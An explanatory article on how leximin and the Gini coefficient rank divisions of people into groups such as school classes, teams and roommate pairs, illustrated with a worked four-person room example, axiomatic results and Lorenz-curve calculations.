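# Leximin and the Gini coefficient as fairness criteria for dividing people into groups

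## From a division of people to a list of utilities

Leximin and the Gini coefficient are two criteria for ranking divisions of people into groups by their fairness. When a school forms classes or a company forms teams, the division determines which people end up in better company than others. Leximin compares two divisions by how well the worst-off person fares in each, and compares the next worst-off only to break a tie. The Gini coefficient, which economists mostly apply to incomes, measures the gaps between how well people fare, relative to the average. Applying either criterion therefore requires first assigning each person a number for how well they fare.

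### Classes, teams and rooms

Schools are the most familiar case. *How Expressive Are Friendly School Partitions?* (Minařík, Moran and Skotnica, 2022) describes a procedure that many schools use at the start of the year. Each pupil lists a few others, typically three, and the teachers look for a division into classes that puts every pupil with at least one person from their list. Under Nord Anglia Education's *Class placement rationale*, each child picks four friends and is guaranteed a class with at least one of them, while staff also consider the mix of boys and girls, nationalities and attainment levels. According to CYP Now's *Best Friends Forever?*, some schools accept no input from children or parents.

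Even the modest promise of one friend each can be impossible to keep. Suppose each pupil lists a single name and the names run in a ring, the first pupil listing the second and so on until the last lists the first. Any split then separates somebody from the only person on their list, so one big class is the only solution. With three names on every list, some division into two classes always keeps the promise. Minařík and colleagues credit this result to the mathematician Alon, who built on a theorem of Thomassen. (The two classes may differ greatly in size; the proof does nothing to even them out.)

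Assigning people to teams or rooms raises the same problem. Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes*, mention coursework groups, desks in shared offices and hiking parties. Li, Micha and colleagues, in *Partitioning Friends Fairly*, start with student volunteers who lead campus tours and prefer to do so with friends, and they note that finding roommates is the case where each group has two members. In *Your College Dorm and Dormmates* (2020), an accommodation administrator has to deal with students' complaints about both their rooms and their roommates.

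A grouping is a division of people into groups, with each person in exactly one group. Mathematicians call it a partition, and game theorists call it a coalition structure.

### Adding up the company

A person's utility in a grouping is a number that measures how well that person fares in it. The usual model makes this number depend only on the other members of the person's own group. For example, a pupil does not care who sits with whom in the class next door. Game theorists call such a problem a hedonic game. Pagano and Schlenga (2026), in *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, credit the idea to Drèze and Greenberg, and its additive version to later work by Bogomolnaia and Jackson and by Banerjee and co-authors.

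That version, the additively separable hedonic game, works as follows. Each person assigns a value to every other person, and a person's utility is the sum of the values that he or she assigns to fellow group members. Write vᵢ(j) for the value that person i assigns to person j. If i belongs to group G, then

uᵢ(G) = Σ vᵢ(j), where the sum runs over every j in G except i.

Someone alone in a group has utility 0. Values need not be mutual, so one person may value another highly and be valued little in return.

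The values can come from simple data. If a pupil gives 1 to each friend on the list and 0 to everybody else, the pupil's utility is the number of listed friends in the class. *On Maximizing Egalitarian Value in K-coalitional Hedonic Games* (Waxman, Kraus and Hazon, 2020) also uses rankings. When pupils may name five friends, the favourite counts 5, the next 4, and so on. *Mechanism Design for Team Formation* (Wright and Vorobeychik, 2015) describes addition as the most natural way to get from ratings of individuals to preferences over whole teams.

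Negative values let the model include people one would rather avoid. In *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (Elkind, Flammini and Varricchio, 2025), each person sorts all the others into friends and enemies. The paper studies two ways of assigning values, and a friend is worth 1 in both. In the first, an enemy is worth −1/n, where n is the number of people, so one friend outweighs any possible number of enemies. In the second, an enemy is worth −n, so no number of friends makes up for one enemy. If three people are in one group and each has one friend and one enemy there, each has utility 2/3 on the first scale and −2 on the second. The weight given to an enemy therefore has a large effect on who counts as badly off.

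Addition also ignores any interaction between the other people in someone's group, so two friends who quarrel with each other add as much to that person's utility as two who get along. Hosseini, Narang and Roy (2024), in *Strategyproof Matching of Roommates and Rooms*, find addition plausible for the members of a group but less suitable when rooms matter too, since living with a close friend may not make up for a room in a remote corner of the campus. They instead use the lower of the two values, so someone who values the roommate at 8 and the room at 2 has utility 2 rather than 10. Leximin and the Gini coefficient can work with either figure, because neither criterion depends on how the utilities were calculated.

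### Four people and two rooms

Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, share two rooms with two beds each, and each person cares only about who their roommate is. The table shows the value that the person in each row assigns to the person in each column.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **B** | 3 | – | 10 | 9 |
| **C** | 5 | 10 | – | 3 |
| **D** | 10 | 10 | 3 | – |

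B and C think highly of each other. D would love to live with A, who values D at only 2.

Without the limit of two beds per room, all four people would be best off sharing one room. A would have a utility of 9, B 22, C 18 and D 23, which is more than any of them could get in a room for two. A single group is likewise best for everyone whenever no value is negative, because adding a member then never lowers anyone's utility. Wright and Vorobeychik, and Li and colleagues, restrict the size of groups for this reason.

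In practice, outside rules or agreements impose the restriction. Under *The School Admissions (Infant Class Sizes) (England) Regulations 2012*, an infant class with a single teacher may not contain more than 30 pupils, apart from certain excepted children. The number of classes is usually fixed too because, as Waxman and colleagues observe, the school and the administration agree on it in advance. *Envy-freeness in 3D Hedonic Games* (2022) gives the example of some amateur chess tournaments, which are for teams of exactly three. Duke of Edinburgh expeditions require hiking groups of four to seven.

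Some numbers of people cannot be divided within such limits. A class of 25 can form six teams of four or five members, but eight people cannot form groups of five to seven, because they are too many for one group and too few for two. Bullinger and colleagues prove that n people can form groups of at least λ and at most μ members exactly when n ≤ ⌊n/λ⌋ × μ, where ⌊n/λ⌋ (n divided by λ, rounded down) is the largest number of groups that the minimum size permits.

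With two beds to a room, the four people can pair up in three ways.

| Grouping | Pairs | A | B | C | D | Sorted profile | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB, CD | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12 | 3 |
| 2 | AC, BD | 4 | 9 | 5 | 10 | (4, 5, 9, 10) | 28 | 4 |
| 3 | AD, BC | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | (2, 10, 10, 10) | 32 | 2 |

The utility profile of a grouping lists each person's utility in that grouping. The sorted profile lists the same utilities from lowest to highest, without names.

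### The sum, the minimum and the Pareto test

Utilitarian welfare is the sum of all utilities. Some writers use the average instead, which gives the same ranking as long as the number of people stays the same. Grouping 3 has the highest utilitarian welfare at 32, an average of 8, followed by Grouping 2 with 28 and Grouping 1 with 12. Egalitarian welfare is the utility of the worst-off person, and the rule of maximizing it is called maximin. Grouping 2 has the highest egalitarian welfare at 4, and Grouping 3 has the lowest.

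The sum and the minimum therefore rank Groupings 2 and 3 differently. Moving from Grouping 2 to Grouping 3, C gains 5, B gains 1, D stays at 10, and A drops from 4 to 2. The sum rises by 4 because B and C together gain 6 while A loses 2. The minimum falls because A was already the worst off. Elkind and colleagues warn that maximising the sum may mean treating some people badly for the sake of a higher total. Waxman and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with school classes. One division gives pupils 3 friends on average but leaves a couple of them with none, while another gives 2.5 on average and at least one to everybody. They expect that many people would consider the first division worse.

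Some comparisons do not force that choice. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The move from Grouping 1 to Grouping 2 is a Pareto improvement because all four people gain: A by 1, B by 6, C by 2 and D by 7. No other move among the three groupings qualifies. Moving into Grouping 3 hurts A, who does worse there than in either of the others, and moving out of it hurts B and C, who do best there.

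The Pareto test thus rules out Grouping 1 and has nothing to offer on the choice between the other two. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, treats efficiency in this sense as a separate matter from distribution, and the example fits: Grouping 1 is perfectly equal and fails the test, while the lopsided Grouping 3 passes it. (With four people one can check every grouping by hand. For a whole year group, finding the best one is a hard computational problem.)

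### What both criteria take for granted

Leximin and the Gini coefficient depend only on a grouping's utility profile, so two groupings with the same profile count as equally fair. A school that wants both boys and girls in every class, or that has promised to place a child with a particular friend, has to account for this separately, either by restricting the groupings it considers or by building the concern into the utilities.

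It also doesn't matter who receives which utility. A grouping that gave A 10, B 5, C 9 and D 4 would rank equally with Grouping 2, because both have the sorted profile (4, 5, 9, 10). Both criteria depend only on this sorted list, which Endriss (2008), in *Social Welfare Orderings*, calls the ordered utility vector. This impartiality is attractive, but it is a drawback in repeated decisions. If A also had the worst room last year, neither criterion accounts for that unless the utilities already reflect it.

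The remaining assumption is that utilities are comparable between people, so that it makes sense to say that A, with 4, is worse off than C, with 5. The numbers alone do not guarantee this. Suppose A reports the same preferences in numbers ten times as large: 30 for B, 40 for C and 20 for D. A's order of preference does not change, but both verdicts are reversed: Grouping 2 now has the largest sum, 64 against 50 for Grouping 3, and Grouping 3 has the highest minimum, 10 against 5. Under the sum, A benefits from reporting larger numbers, a weakness that Pagano and Schlenga describe as competing by "naming the bigger number". Under the minimum, A ends up with D, the roommate A wanted least. Friend lists of a fixed length limit such inflation because every pupil has the same few points to give, but a friend may still mean more to one child than to another.

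In *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010) concede that it is debatable to assume people's utilities can be compared. One reason to accept the assumption is that little is possible without it. Arrow's theorem, a founding result of the theory of collective choice, shows that no rule can turn people's separate rankings into one social ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (2004), Blackorby and Bossert argue that the most promising way to avoid this result is to allow richer information, including comparisons between people.

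### Persons or groups

One can also compare whole groups, which can give different answers. In *Two-Stage Student Team Formation in Practice*, Sun, Deng and Papageorgiou (2026) divided 238 engineering students in two cohorts into teams of about six. They first used the students' nominations of teammates to form fixed units of two or three, then paired the units so that the teams' average grades were close. The spread in average grades between teams was 26% of what random assignment would produce in one cohort, and 34% in the other. This is a kind of fairness between teams, which matters if they compete for marks, but it doesn't show how individual students fared. Of the students who submitted valid nominations, 80.4% got at least one teammate they had asked for.

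The choice matters in the four-person example. If we add up the utilities within each room, the totals are 6 and 6 in Grouping 1, 9 and 19 in Grouping 2, and 12 and 20 in Grouping 3. The worse-off room does best in Grouping 3. But A and D share that room, and its total of 12 consists of 10 for D and 2 for A, the lowest utility anyone has in any of the three groupings. The room total hides A, the person we should identify if we are concerned with the worst-off. Below, "worst-off" therefore refers to a person, unless it appears next to "group" or "team".

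## How leximin ranks groupings

Leximin is short for lexicographic maximin, and it works the way one puts two words in alphabetical order. One compares the first letters, and goes on to the second letters only if the first ones match. To compare two groupings by leximin:

1. Sort each utility profile from lowest to highest.
2. Starting from the bottom, find the first position where the two lists differ.
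3. Rank the grouping with the higher entry in that position above the other. If the lists never differ, the groupings are equally good.

Let u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎ be the sorted values of a profile u. Leximin ranks u above v exactly when there is a position k with u₍ₖ₎ > v₍ₖ₎ and u₍ᵢ₎ = v₍ᵢ₎ for every i < k.

For the four people sharing two rooms, the sorted profiles are (3, 3, 3, 3) for Grouping 1, (4, 5, 9, 10) for Grouping 2 and (2, 10, 10, 10) for Grouping 3. The first entries, 3, 4 and 2, all differ, so leximin ranks Grouping 2 first, Grouping 1 second and Grouping 3 last. Grouping 3 ranks below Grouping 1 despite having a total of 32 against 12, because A gets only 2 in Grouping 3, while everyone gets 3 in Grouping 1.

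Leximin compares positions in the two lists, so the second worst-off person in one grouping may be a different person from the second worst-off in the other. Unlike the Pareto test, it can compare any two groupings. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2025) describe this as a basic property of the ordering in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*. They also list problems to which researchers have applied leximin, including selecting citizens' assemblies and allocating unused classrooms.

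An equivalent version of leximin counts the people at each utility level instead of sorting them. The grouping with fewer people at the lowest level where the counts differ ranks higher. This version is often easier to use for a school class, where many pupils have the same utility. Suppose 25 pupils have each listed three friends, and the school is choosing between two divisions into classes.

| | No friends | 1 friend | 2 friends | 3 friends | Total |
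|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Division X** | 1 pupil | 4 pupils | 10 pupils | 10 pupils | 54 |
| **Division Y** | 1 pupil | 6 pupils | 2 pupils | 16 pupils | 58 |

Both divisions leave one pupil without a listed friend. Four pupils have exactly one listed friend in X, compared with six in Y, so leximin ranks X higher, even though Y gives six more pupils all three of their friends.

### Where maximin gets stuck

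Maximin, which compares only the lowest utilities, also ranks the three room groupings in the order 2, 1, 3. But if A valued D at 3 instead of 2, Grouping 3 would have the profile (3, 10, 10, 10), and maximin would rank it equal to Grouping 1, with (3, 3, 3, 3). Yet moving from Grouping 1 to Grouping 3 would be a Pareto improvement, because A would stay at 3 and the other three would each go from 3 to 10. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest utilities, 10 and 3, and ranks Grouping 3 higher.

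Such ties are common when utilities are small whole numbers. In the extreme case, one pupil lists only children who have since moved away. That pupil has utility 0 in every division, so if no utility is negative, maximin ranks all divisions equally, regardless of the other pupils' utilities.

This way of breaking ties comes from the philosophy of social justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published in 1971), Rawls defends the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. He applies the principle to a society's basic institutions and measures the prospects of representative members of social classes by an index of goods such as income and authority, so the principle differs considerably from a rule about roommates' utilities. But he also states a "lexical" version with the same structure as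 leximin. It first maximises the welfare of the worst-off representative person, then, among arrangements that tie, the welfare of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off. In a footnote, he refers the reader to Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970).

Rawls did not expect to need the lexical version of his principle. He argues that if the better-off stand to gain a significant amount, there will surely be some way to let the less advantaged gain as well. The simpler version relies on an assumption he calls close-knitness: nobody's prospects can rise or fall without changing everybody else's. This may be plausible for an economy with taxes and wages, but it is not plausible for school classes. Two pupils can trade classes without affecting a classmate who listed neither of them as a friend, and they have no way to pass on part of their gain.

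Sen points out in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976) that maximin can violate the Pareto principle but its lexicographic version, which he calls leximin for short, does not.

### Three axioms that leave only leximin

In the mid-1970s several economists looked for basic principles that together single out leximin. Hammond, in *Abstracts of Articles and Research Papers*, summarises a 1976 article showing that if welfare can be compared between people, leximin is the only rule that meets an equity axiom, a requirement of equal treatment and suitably modified versions of Arrow's conditions. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, use Hammond's argument and note that Strasnick independently reached a similar theorem. In the short form that Bosmans and Ooghe give for rankings of utility profiles, leximin is the only criterion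 that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto and Hammond equity.

Anonymity is the impartiality that leximin shares with the Gini coefficient: it makes no difference who receives which utility.

Strong Pareto means that every Pareto improvement makes a profile better. Maximin satisfies anonymity but fails strong Pareto, because it ranks (3, 10, 10, 10) no higher than (3, 3, 3, 3).

Hammond equity applies when two people's utilities change and everybody else's stay the same. If the worse-off person gains, the better-off person loses, and the first still has no more than the second, the new profile is no worse than the old one. For example, the new profile is no worse if one person goes from 2 to 3 and another from 10 to 4, although the first gains only 1 and the second loses 6. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) defines the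 transfer principle, a standard axiom about inequality, by the same conditions plus the requirement that the two people's total stay constant, so that the gain equals the loss.

Some authors use a stricter version of Hammond equity, under which such a change always makes the profile better. Given strong Pareto, the two versions are equivalent. For example, the weaker version implies that (2.5, 4) is at least as good as (2, 10), and strong Pareto implies that (3, 4) is better than (2.5, 4). Together they imply that (3, 4) is better than (2, 10), as the stricter version requires.

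For two people, the proof that only leximin is left takes a few lines. Let x and y be two profiles, and suppose first that the lowest utility is higher in x. If the highest utility in x is at least as high as in y, then x is better by strong Pareto, together with anonymity if the two people have switched places. The case is harder when the better-off person does better in y, as with x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 100). Sen's proof uses a third profile z whose utilities both lie between the two minimums, such as (1.5, 2).

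- From y to z, the worse-off person gains 0.5, the better-off person loses 98, and their order stays the same. By Hammond equity, z is at least as good as y.
- From z to x, both people gain. By strong Pareto, x is better than z.

Hence x is better than y. If the two minimums are equal, the profile with the higher maximum is better by strong Pareto, and if the maximums are equal too, the profiles are equally good by anonymity. Leximin ranks the profiles the same way in each case. The argument does not depend on the number 100.

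### One person against many

Hammond equity is about two people, but together with the other axioms it settles conflicts among any number. Moving from Grouping 3 to Grouping 2 in the room example helps A at the expense of both B and C. One can split the move into two steps, each with a single loser:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After step 1 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
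| Grouping 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 10 |

Hammond equity supports each step, so Grouping 2 must rank above Grouping 3. The same method works for any number of losers if the worst-off person's gain is split into one small part per loser and each step pairs one part with one person's loss. Suppose one pupil in a class of 25 has no friends there and the other 24 have five each, and an alternative would give all 25 exactly one. Leximin ranks the alternative higher, even though only one pupil gains a friend, 24 lose four each, and the total falls from 120 to 25.

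Leximin compares two groupings by sorting the utilities of the people affected by a change from one to the other, from lowest to highest. The grouping with the higher utility at the lowest position where the two lists differ ranks higher. A change is therefore an improvement, however small the gain, if the worst-off person affected gains and none of the others ends up as low as that person started. But raising A from 2 to 4 would not be an improvement if C fell from 10 to 1. The size and number of losses higher up do not matter. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, considers this disregard for the overall loss of welfare a major drawback.

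Sen sees the problem with leximin as arising in the move from two people to many. With two people and no information about the size of gains and losses, it seems reasonable to give priority to the worse-off. But "does this really make sense in a billion-person community", Sen asks, if everybody else's interests go the other way? Suppose one person would gain 3 and two others would lose 2 each. The gain is larger than either loss alone but smaller than the combined loss of 4. Adding losers can therefore reverse the ranking by total utility, but not the ranking by leximin.

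The argument relies on the ranking of intermediate profiles such as (3, 9, 10, 10), which no assignment of roommates in the example produces. It can use them because the theorem's axioms apply to every conceivable profile. A defender of Hammond equity could avoid the extreme conclusion in some cases by accepting the principle only for choices between actual groupings. But the ranking would then depend on which groupings happen to be available, which seems hard to justify if the aim is to say which of two outcomes is fairer.

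### When only the order of utilities is meaningful

The complaint about large losses requires comparing the size of one person's loss with the size of another's gain. Sen accepts that the complaint has less force when our notion of such differences is less clear. If we know only who is better off than whom, we can't state the complaint at all.

Leximin requires only that knowledge. If we apply the same increasing function to everyone's utilities, the sorted lists keep their order, equal entries stay equal, and the first difference stays in the same position with the same sign. For example, we could stretch the bottom of the scale by replacing the utilities 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 with 0, 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

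| Grouping | Old profile | Old sum | New profile | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12 | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 12 |
| 2 | (4, 5, 9, 10) | 28 | (6, 7, 9, 10) | 32 |
| 3 | (2, 10, 10, 10) | 32 | (0, 10, 10, 10) | 30 |

Leximin ranks Grouping 2 first, Grouping 1 second and Grouping 3 third on both scales. The sum puts Grouping 3 first on the old scale and Grouping 2 first on the new one. The Gini coefficient also depends on the scale, and Sen remarks that the usual measures of inequality are not defined when welfare levels can be ordered but the differences between them have no meaning.

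This robustness has two limits. First, everybody's utilities must change by the same function. When A alone multiplied all reported values by ten, a different person became worst off and the leximin ranking changed. Second, the function must apply to the finished utilities, not to the values we add to get them. In groups of three, someone with companions valued at 2 and 2 has utility 4, more than the 3 from companions valued at 3 and 0. If we square the values before adding, the utilities become 8 and 9, reversing the order. An additively separable hedonic game thus presupposes more than an order of the values, even though leximin depends only on the order of the resulting utilities.

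D'Aspremont and Gevers show most clearly how much depends on the available information. They characterise both leximin and utilitarianism, which ranks by the sum of utilities. Both rankings satisfy anonymity and strong Pareto, and neither is affected by people whose utility is the same under both options. They differ in which changes of scale must leave the ranking unchanged. For utilitarianism, the change is adding a separate constant to each person's utility, which preserves the size of gains and losses but not comparisons of who is worse off. For leximin, it is applying the same increasing function to everyone's utility, which preserves comparisons of levels but not of gains.

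If only levels are comparable, leximin has few alternatives. Under the conditions of d'Aspremont and Gevers, either the worse-off person prevails in every two-person conflict or the better-off person does. The second option leads to leximax, which compares the best-off people first and ranks the room groupings 3, 2, 1. They exclude leximax with an axiom that forbids it, which leaves only leximin. d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt the practical argument that leximin is preferable because levels are easier to find out than differences. Once we compare people's utilities at all, they think, this advantage is an illusion, and both levels and gains should count as comparable. In that case the theorem no longer implies leximin, and Hammond equity needs a separate defence.

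### What equality alone decides

Strong Pareto is a demand for efficiency, so Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2017) drop it in *Hammond's Equity Principle and the Measurement of Ordinal Inequalities* to see how much of leximin comes from a concern for equality. They define a Hammond progressive transfer as a change that Hammond equity approves, in which one person moves up and a better-off person moves down without the two changing order. One profile is more equal than another if a series of such transfers, with people exchanging places where necessary, turns the second into the first.

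Gravel and colleagues use leximin and its mirror image, the antileximax, to test whether a series of Hammond transfers leads from one profile to another. The antileximax starts at the top of the sorted lists and ranks a profile higher if its best-off person has less. If the best-off are equal, it compares the second best-off, and so on downwards. Gravel and colleagues prove that, for profiles with different sorted lists, such a series exists exactly when both criteria rank the second profile higher. The series needs at most n − 1 transfers for n people.

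In the room example, the antileximax puts Grouping 1 first, because nobody there has more than 3. Groupings 2 and 3 both have a maximum of 10, but the second-highest utility is 9 in Grouping 2 and 10 in Grouping 3, so Grouping 2 comes second. The order is therefore 1, 2, 3, whereas leximin's is 2, 1, 3. Both rules rank Grouping 3 last, so equality alone is enough to rule it out. They disagree about Groupings 1 and 2, which equality in this sense does not rank. Adding strong Pareto puts Grouping 2 first, since everybody is better off in it than in Grouping 1, and in general gives leximin. Adding the opposite axiom instead, that less for anybody is always better, gives the antileximax, which would make sense if the numbers measured a burden, such as each person's share of some waste.

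A Hammond transfer reduces inequality between the two people involved, but Gravel and colleagues acknowledge that it less obviously does so when there are more people. If A rises from 2 to 3 and B falls from 10 to 4 while C and D stay at 10, A and B are closer together, but B is now far from C and D. They also call using these criteria a "somewhat extreme view" when the size of gains and losses is meaningful, because any narrowing of a gap then counts as worthwhile, however large the loss.

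### Scores for leximin

If utilities can be any real numbers, no continuous score can replace the step-by-step comparison. Such a score would always give the better of two groupings the higher number, and tiny changes in utility would never make it jump. Sakamoto gives a two-person example. Leximin ranks (1, 3) above (1, 2). It also ranks (1 + ε, 2) above (1, 3) for every ε between 0 and 1, because the lowest utility is higher. As ε shrinks towards 0, (1 + ε, 2) approaches (1, 2), but its score stays above that of (1, 3). A continuous score would therefore have to be at least as high for (1, 2) as for (1, 3), which contradicts the first ranking.

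The example uses only strong Pareto and Hammond equity, so anyone who accepts both has to give up continuity. Maximin is continuous and satisfies the weaker version of Hammond equity, but it violates strong Pareto.

Leximin's lack of continuity matters when the data are imprecise. If A's value for D were 3.99, Grouping 3 would have the profile (3.99, 10, 10, 10) and would rank below Grouping 2, with (4, 5, 9, 10), because a hundredth of a point for A outweighs 5 points for C and 1 for B. At a value of 4, the ranking would reverse. Few roommate questionnaires are accurate to a hundredth of a point.

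Even a score that jumps cannot represent leximin on all real-valued profiles, a result that *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) credits to Moulin. To see why, consider the profiles (x, x + 1) and (x, x + 2) for any number x. The second must score higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, since a higher x always wins. There would have to be as many separate gaps as there are real numbers. But every gap contains a fraction, and there are too few fractions to go round, because one can number all fractions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and one cannot do this with the real numbers. (Leximin is still the limit of a family of rank-weighted sums, as the weight on the lower positions becomes overwhelming.)

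With whole-number utilities, such as counts of friends, the obstacle disappears. For n people, leximin ranks groupings in the same order as the sum

S = Σ (n + 1)^(−uᵢ),

where the sum runs over all people and a lower S is better. With four people each term is 5 to the power of minus the person's utility.

| Grouping | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5⁻⁴ + 5⁻⁵ + 5⁻⁹ + 5⁻¹⁰ | about 0.0019 |
| 1 | 4 × 5⁻³ | 0.032 |
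| 3 | 5⁻² + 3 × 5⁻¹⁰ | about 0.040 |

The order is 2, 1, 3, as before. The formula works because one person at utility k contributes (n + 1)^(−k), while n people at k + 1 or above together contribute at most n × (n + 1)^(−k−1), which is less. Having one fewer person at the lowest level where two groupings differ therefore outweighs any differences above it.

If we write S in base n + 1, here base 5, the k-th digit after the point is the number of people with utility k. Grouping 2 has S = 0.0001100011, Grouping 1 has 0.004, and Grouping 3 has 0.0100000003. Comparing two values of S digit by digit is therefore the same as comparing head counts from the lowest utility level up.

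Utilities that are not whole numbers can often be treated the same way, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not change the leximin ranking. If a friend counts 1 and an enemy −1/n, multiplying by n makes every utility a whole number. On a computer, however, rounding can make the formula inaccurate. When 25 pupils each rank five friends, utilities go up to 15, and a pupil with utility 15 contributes about 6 × 10⁻²², while a pupil with utility 0 contributes 1. Standard arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so it loses the smaller term when it adds the two. A program can avoid this by comparing the head counts directly or using exact whole-number arithmetic.

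## How the Gini coefficient scores a grouping

The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the utilities in a grouping are, with 0 meaning perfect equality. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini devised it in the 1910s, and it is now the usual measure of income inequality. Unlike leximin, it depends on the size of the differences between people's utilities.

To calculate it, add up the utility gaps between all pairs of people and divide by the number of people times total utility:

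G = Σ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (n × T),

where the sum counts each pair once, n is the number of people and T is their total utility. The four people in the room example form six pairs.

| Grouping | Sorted profile | Gaps | Sum of gaps | n × T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 5, 9, 10) | 1, 5, 6, 4, 5, 1 | 22 | 112 | 0.196 |
| 3 | (2, 10, 10, 10) | 8, 8, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 24 | 128 | 0.1875 |

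A lower score means a more equal grouping, so the Gini coefficient ranks the groupings 1, 3, 2. Grouping 3 ranks above Grouping 2 even though A's utility is only 2 in Grouping 3 and leximin ranks that grouping last. The gaps in Grouping 3 are about 9% larger in total than those in Grouping 2, but total utility is about 14% larger. Dividing the gaps by total utility therefore gives Grouping 3 the lower score.

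Sen gave the formula a psychological interpretation in 1973, which Stark (2024) quotes in *A Note on Sen's Representation of the Gini Coefficient*. Of any two people, the one with less is "suffering from some depression on finding his income to be lower", in proportion to the gap. In Grouping 2, A suffers 12 (1 + 5 + 6), C suffers 9 and B suffers 1, for a total of 22. The total in Grouping 3 is close, at 24, but A bears all of it.

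The reading also assumes that people compare themselves with everybody. Stark imagines four farmers in separate valleys who can all see a fifth farm on high ground but not one another's farms. Pupils, too, may compare themselves mainly with their classmates, but the formula gives a gap between pupils in different classes the same weight as a gap between classmates.

### The area around the Lorenz curve

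Gini defined the coefficient as an area above the Lorenz curve, according to Creedy (2021) in *Distributional Comparisons Using the Gini Inequality Measure*. For each fraction of people, counted from the worst off, the curve shows the share of total utility they hold.

| | Worst-off quarter | Worst-off half | Worst-off three quarters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grouping 1** | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
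| **Grouping 2** | 14.3% | 32.1% | 64.3% | 100% |
| **Grouping 3** | 6.3% | 37.5% | 68.8% | 100% |

Under perfect equality the curve is a diagonal line, as for Grouping 1. Otherwise it falls below the diagonal, and G is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. For Grouping 2, straight lines connect the points, and the area under the curve divides into four strips, each a quarter wide. Their areas add up to (0.143 + 0.321 + 0.643 + 0.5)/4 = 0.402, where the last point counts half because it borders only one strip. The area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the area between the two is 0.098, and twice that is 0.196, as before.

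The two definitions agree for every profile. Let Lₖ be the share of the k worst-off people. The area under the curve is (L₁ + … + Lₙ − ½)/n. The lowest utility is part of all n shares, the second lowest of n − 1 shares, and so on, which gives

G = 1 + 1/n − 2 Σ (n + 1 − i) u₍ᵢ₎ / (n × T).

The sum of the pairwise gaps in a sorted profile is Σ (2i − n − 1) u₍ᵢ₎, because u₍ᵢ₎ is the higher utility in i − 1 pairs and the lower one in n − i pairs. For four people the weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the sum for Grouping 2 is −12 − 5 + 9 + 30 = 22. Writing 1 + 1/n as (n + 1)T/(n × T) turns the first formula into the second, because (n + 1) − 2(n + 1 − i) = 2i − n − 1.

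The curves for Groupings 2 and 3 cross. Grouping 2 gives the worst-off quarter a larger share, by 8 percentage points, while Grouping 3 gives larger shares to the worst-off half and the worst-off three-quarters, by about 5 and 4 points. The Gini coefficient adds up these differences, so Grouping 3 scores slightly better.

### The effect of a transfer

Most measures of inequality obey the transfer principle, also called the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving utility from a better-off to a worse-off person, without reversing their order, reduces inequality. The principle applies even though people can't transfer their contentment with a roommate, because it only compares utility profiles. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2022), in *Inequality measurement for bounded variables*, make the same point about education, noting that we don't have to "uneducate" anyone to judge which of two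 hypothetical situations is more equal.

The Gini coefficient satisfies the principle, and the size of a transfer's effect depends on the ranks of the two people involved. Suppose the person at rank j gives an amount ε to the person at the lower rank i. The gap between them shrinks by 2ε. Each person ranked between them is now ε closer to both, which reduces the sum of the gaps by another 2ε. For each person ranked above or below the pair, one gap grows by ε and another shrinks by ε, so the changes cancel. The sum of the gaps therefore falls by 2(j − i)ε, and G falls by 2(j − i)ε/(n × T).

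In Grouping 2, D could give half a point to any of the others.

| Recipient | New sorted profile | Ranks crossed | Sum of gaps | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (4, 5, 9.5, 9.5) | 1 | 21 | 0.188 |
| C | (4, 5.5, 9, 9.5) | 2 | 20 | 0.179 |
| A | (4.5, 5, 9, 9.5) | 3 | 19 | 0.170 |

A small transfer between neighbours in the ranking has the same effect on the Gini coefficient anywhere in the distribution, and a transfer from the very top to the very bottom has the largest effect. Gastwirth uses the rank formula to show this in *Is the Gini index of inequality overly sensitive to changes*, correcting many economists' description of the coefficient as especially sensitive to the middle. Their description has some truth, because people tend to crowd together in the middle, so a larger transfer there changes more people's ranks.

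The effect of a transfer of a given size on the sum of the gaps depends only on people's ranks, not on their utility levels. Chateauneuf, Gajdos and Wilthien (2002), in *The Principle of Strong Diminishing Transfer*, note that some writers see this as a limitation. If C gives A half a point, the sum of the gaps falls by exactly 1 both in Grouping 2, where C is only 1 ahead of A, and in Grouping 3, where C is 8 ahead. In Grouping 3, A gets closer to everyone, but C drops behind B and D, which offsets half of the improvement.

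The transfer principle is open to doubt when there are more than two people. Creedy considers incomes of 5, 20 and 30. If the richest person gives 5 to the middle one, the incomes become 5, 25 and 25, and G falls from 0.303 to 0.242. But the poorest person gains nothing and is now 20 behind the next person instead of 15.

(The principle covers only changes that leave the total as it was. When one person gains and nobody loses, G can move either way.)
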